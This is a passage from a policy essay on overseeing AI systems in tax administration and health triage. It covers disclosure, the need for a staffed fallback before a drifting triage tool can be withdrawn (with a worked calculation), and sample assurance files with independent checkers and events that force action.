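Nathwani's proposals fit this approach fairly well. HMRC would tell taxpayers when AI had played a part in a decision that directly affected them, and explain the outcome in their case. It would also have to set out how it determines risk levels, with limits for security reasons that the public would have a say in. The paper also points out that disclosure rules can't solve the problem of a model that is too complicated to follow, because an officer who explains its decision is only guessing at the reasoning. An agency could avoid this by telling people only about facts that an officer has checked independently, such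 as a missing payslip.

There is much less reason to keep triage systems secret than tax systems. A few patients may exaggerate to get an appointment, but they have little to gain by learning how to hide serious symptoms. Suppliers may want to protect trade secrets, but the health service can make access a condition of the contract. Publishing a triage system's question tree would also let clinicians elsewhere check it for mistakes.

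### Why withdrawal needs a fallback

The power to stop a model is of little use if stopping it would do more harm than leaving it on. Suppose a triage tool has a million users a year, 5,000 of whom have emergencies. Drift has raised the number of emergencies it misses to 1,000 a year, or 20%, and a regulator is considering whether to withdraw it.

Suppose clinicians miss 10% of the emergencies among the requests they handle, and half of the emergencies among the requests they can't handle don't get care in time. If clinicians can handle a share c of all requests, the share of emergencies missed without the tool is 0.1c + 0.5(1 − c).

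| Share of requests that clinicians can handle | Emergencies missed without the tool | Would withdrawing the tool help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 10% | Yes, it would halve the misses |
| 75% | 20% | It would make no difference |
| 40% | 34% | No, misses would rise from 1,000 to 1,700 a year |

If a service has clinicians for only 40% of requests, a regulator who cares about patients would have to leave a tool running even if it missed a fifth of emergencies, because withdrawing it would make sense only if it missed more than a third. The regulator has the same legal power in all three rows, but has a good reason to use that power only against the first service's tool.

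The supplier can tell that its government customer can't credibly threaten to stop using the tool, so it has less reason to hurry with repairs.

Existing rules mostly don't address this problem. If the IRS can't reduce the risks of a high-impact system, its policy requires it to suspend access, halt operations, secure the data and begin to fix the problem. None of these steps provides staff to do the system's work in the meantime. Canada's rules come closer because they call for continuity plans, but a plan still needs trained people to carry it out.

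When the fallback is weak, a regulator can start by restricting the system. It could make the triage service restore the tool's previous version, or have clinicians check any older patient's request that the tool rates as non-urgent. These checks would use scarce clinicians where they are most likely to catch a missed emergency. The regulator should also set a date by which the service must have enough staff to withdraw the tool completely.

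In tax, careful timing can also reduce the risk of ordering an agency to stop using a system. An order to stop using an audit selection model could probably take effect within weeks. An order to stop refund screening would be reckless in February but fairly safe in August. During the filing season, an overseer could instead require the agency to release any refund it has held for five weeks unless an employee has found evidence against the claim.

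### An assurance file

Assurance is evidence, checked by someone independent, that a system is fit for a stated use. An agency can keep this evidence in one short file for each use of a model, so two offices that use the same model for different purposes need two files. The first page should list the system's purpose, the current version, the person who approved it and the person with authority to switch it off.

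The table below shows a possible file for a triage tool. The dates and limits are suggestions, and a real service would replace phrases such as "clearly higher" with numbers before the tool went live.

| Claim | Evidence | Independent checker | Review date | Event that forces action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | Missed emergencies, counted from linked hospital, ambulance and death records | University team that the regulator appoints | Every January, and before each new version | The tool misses more emergencies than unaided staff: restore the old version or withdraw the tool |
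| Fair | Missed emergencies by age, sex, ethnicity and language; repeat tests with one personal detail changed | Equality regulator | January and July | The miss rate for one group is clearly higher than with nurses: clinicians review all requests from that group |
| Contestable | Time a patient waits for a clinician who can overrule the tool | Health ombudsman | First week of each quarter | Waits pass the agreed limit: the tool stops giving self-care advice without a clinician |
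| Recoverable | Results of the last unannounced exercise; time taken to list everyone who used a faulty version | Emergency planners from another region | March and October | The service fails an exercise: no new users until it passes |
| Staffed | Clinicians on each shift who have recently triaged without the tool, and their scores on recorded calls | Health inspectorate | First week of each quarter | Numbers fall below the minimum: no further automation until the service has hired more |

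A tax administration's file could look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Independent checker | Review date | Event that forces action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | Tax found per hour, compared with audits that staff chose without scores; errors found in random audits | National audit office | Every September | The model does no better than staff for two years: withdraw it |
| Fair | Audit rates and results for different groups | Outside researchers with confidential access | Every September | One group faces more audits than its unpaid tax can explain: stop selecting that kind of audit by model |
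| Contestable | Reasons given to taxpayers; causes of successful appeals | Tax ombudsman | March and September | Several appeals succeed for the same cause: pause similar cases and reopen old ones |
| Recoverable | One day's refund claims screened with the old fixed rules | Security auditors from another department | Every November, before the filing season | The old rules miss too much fraud: repair them before the season starts |
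| Staffed | Employees who can select returns by hand or retrain the model; number of random audits completed | Legislature's budget office | Before each annual budget | Staff or random audits fall below the minimum: no new models |

The checkers need guaranteed funding and access, and the agency shouldn't be able to choose or dismiss them. They also need staff who understand the work, such as clinicians at the health inspectorate.

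An overdue review should count as a failed one. Otherwise an agency can avoid bad news by never finishing the review, and the busiest agencies will be the most tempted to do so. Under this rule, the two IRS systems without impact assessments would have stopped in April 2026. If those systems were used only to select audits, staff could probably have taken over until the IRS finished the assessments. When staff can't replace a system, a missed review should automatically freeze any expansion and require the agency to start hiring the people it would need to withdraw the system.

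Failures on the last two claims should get attention first, even though a failure on accuracy looks more urgent. Hiring and training staff takes months, so a service with an excellent tool but nobody who could take over its work should start hiring while the tool still works.
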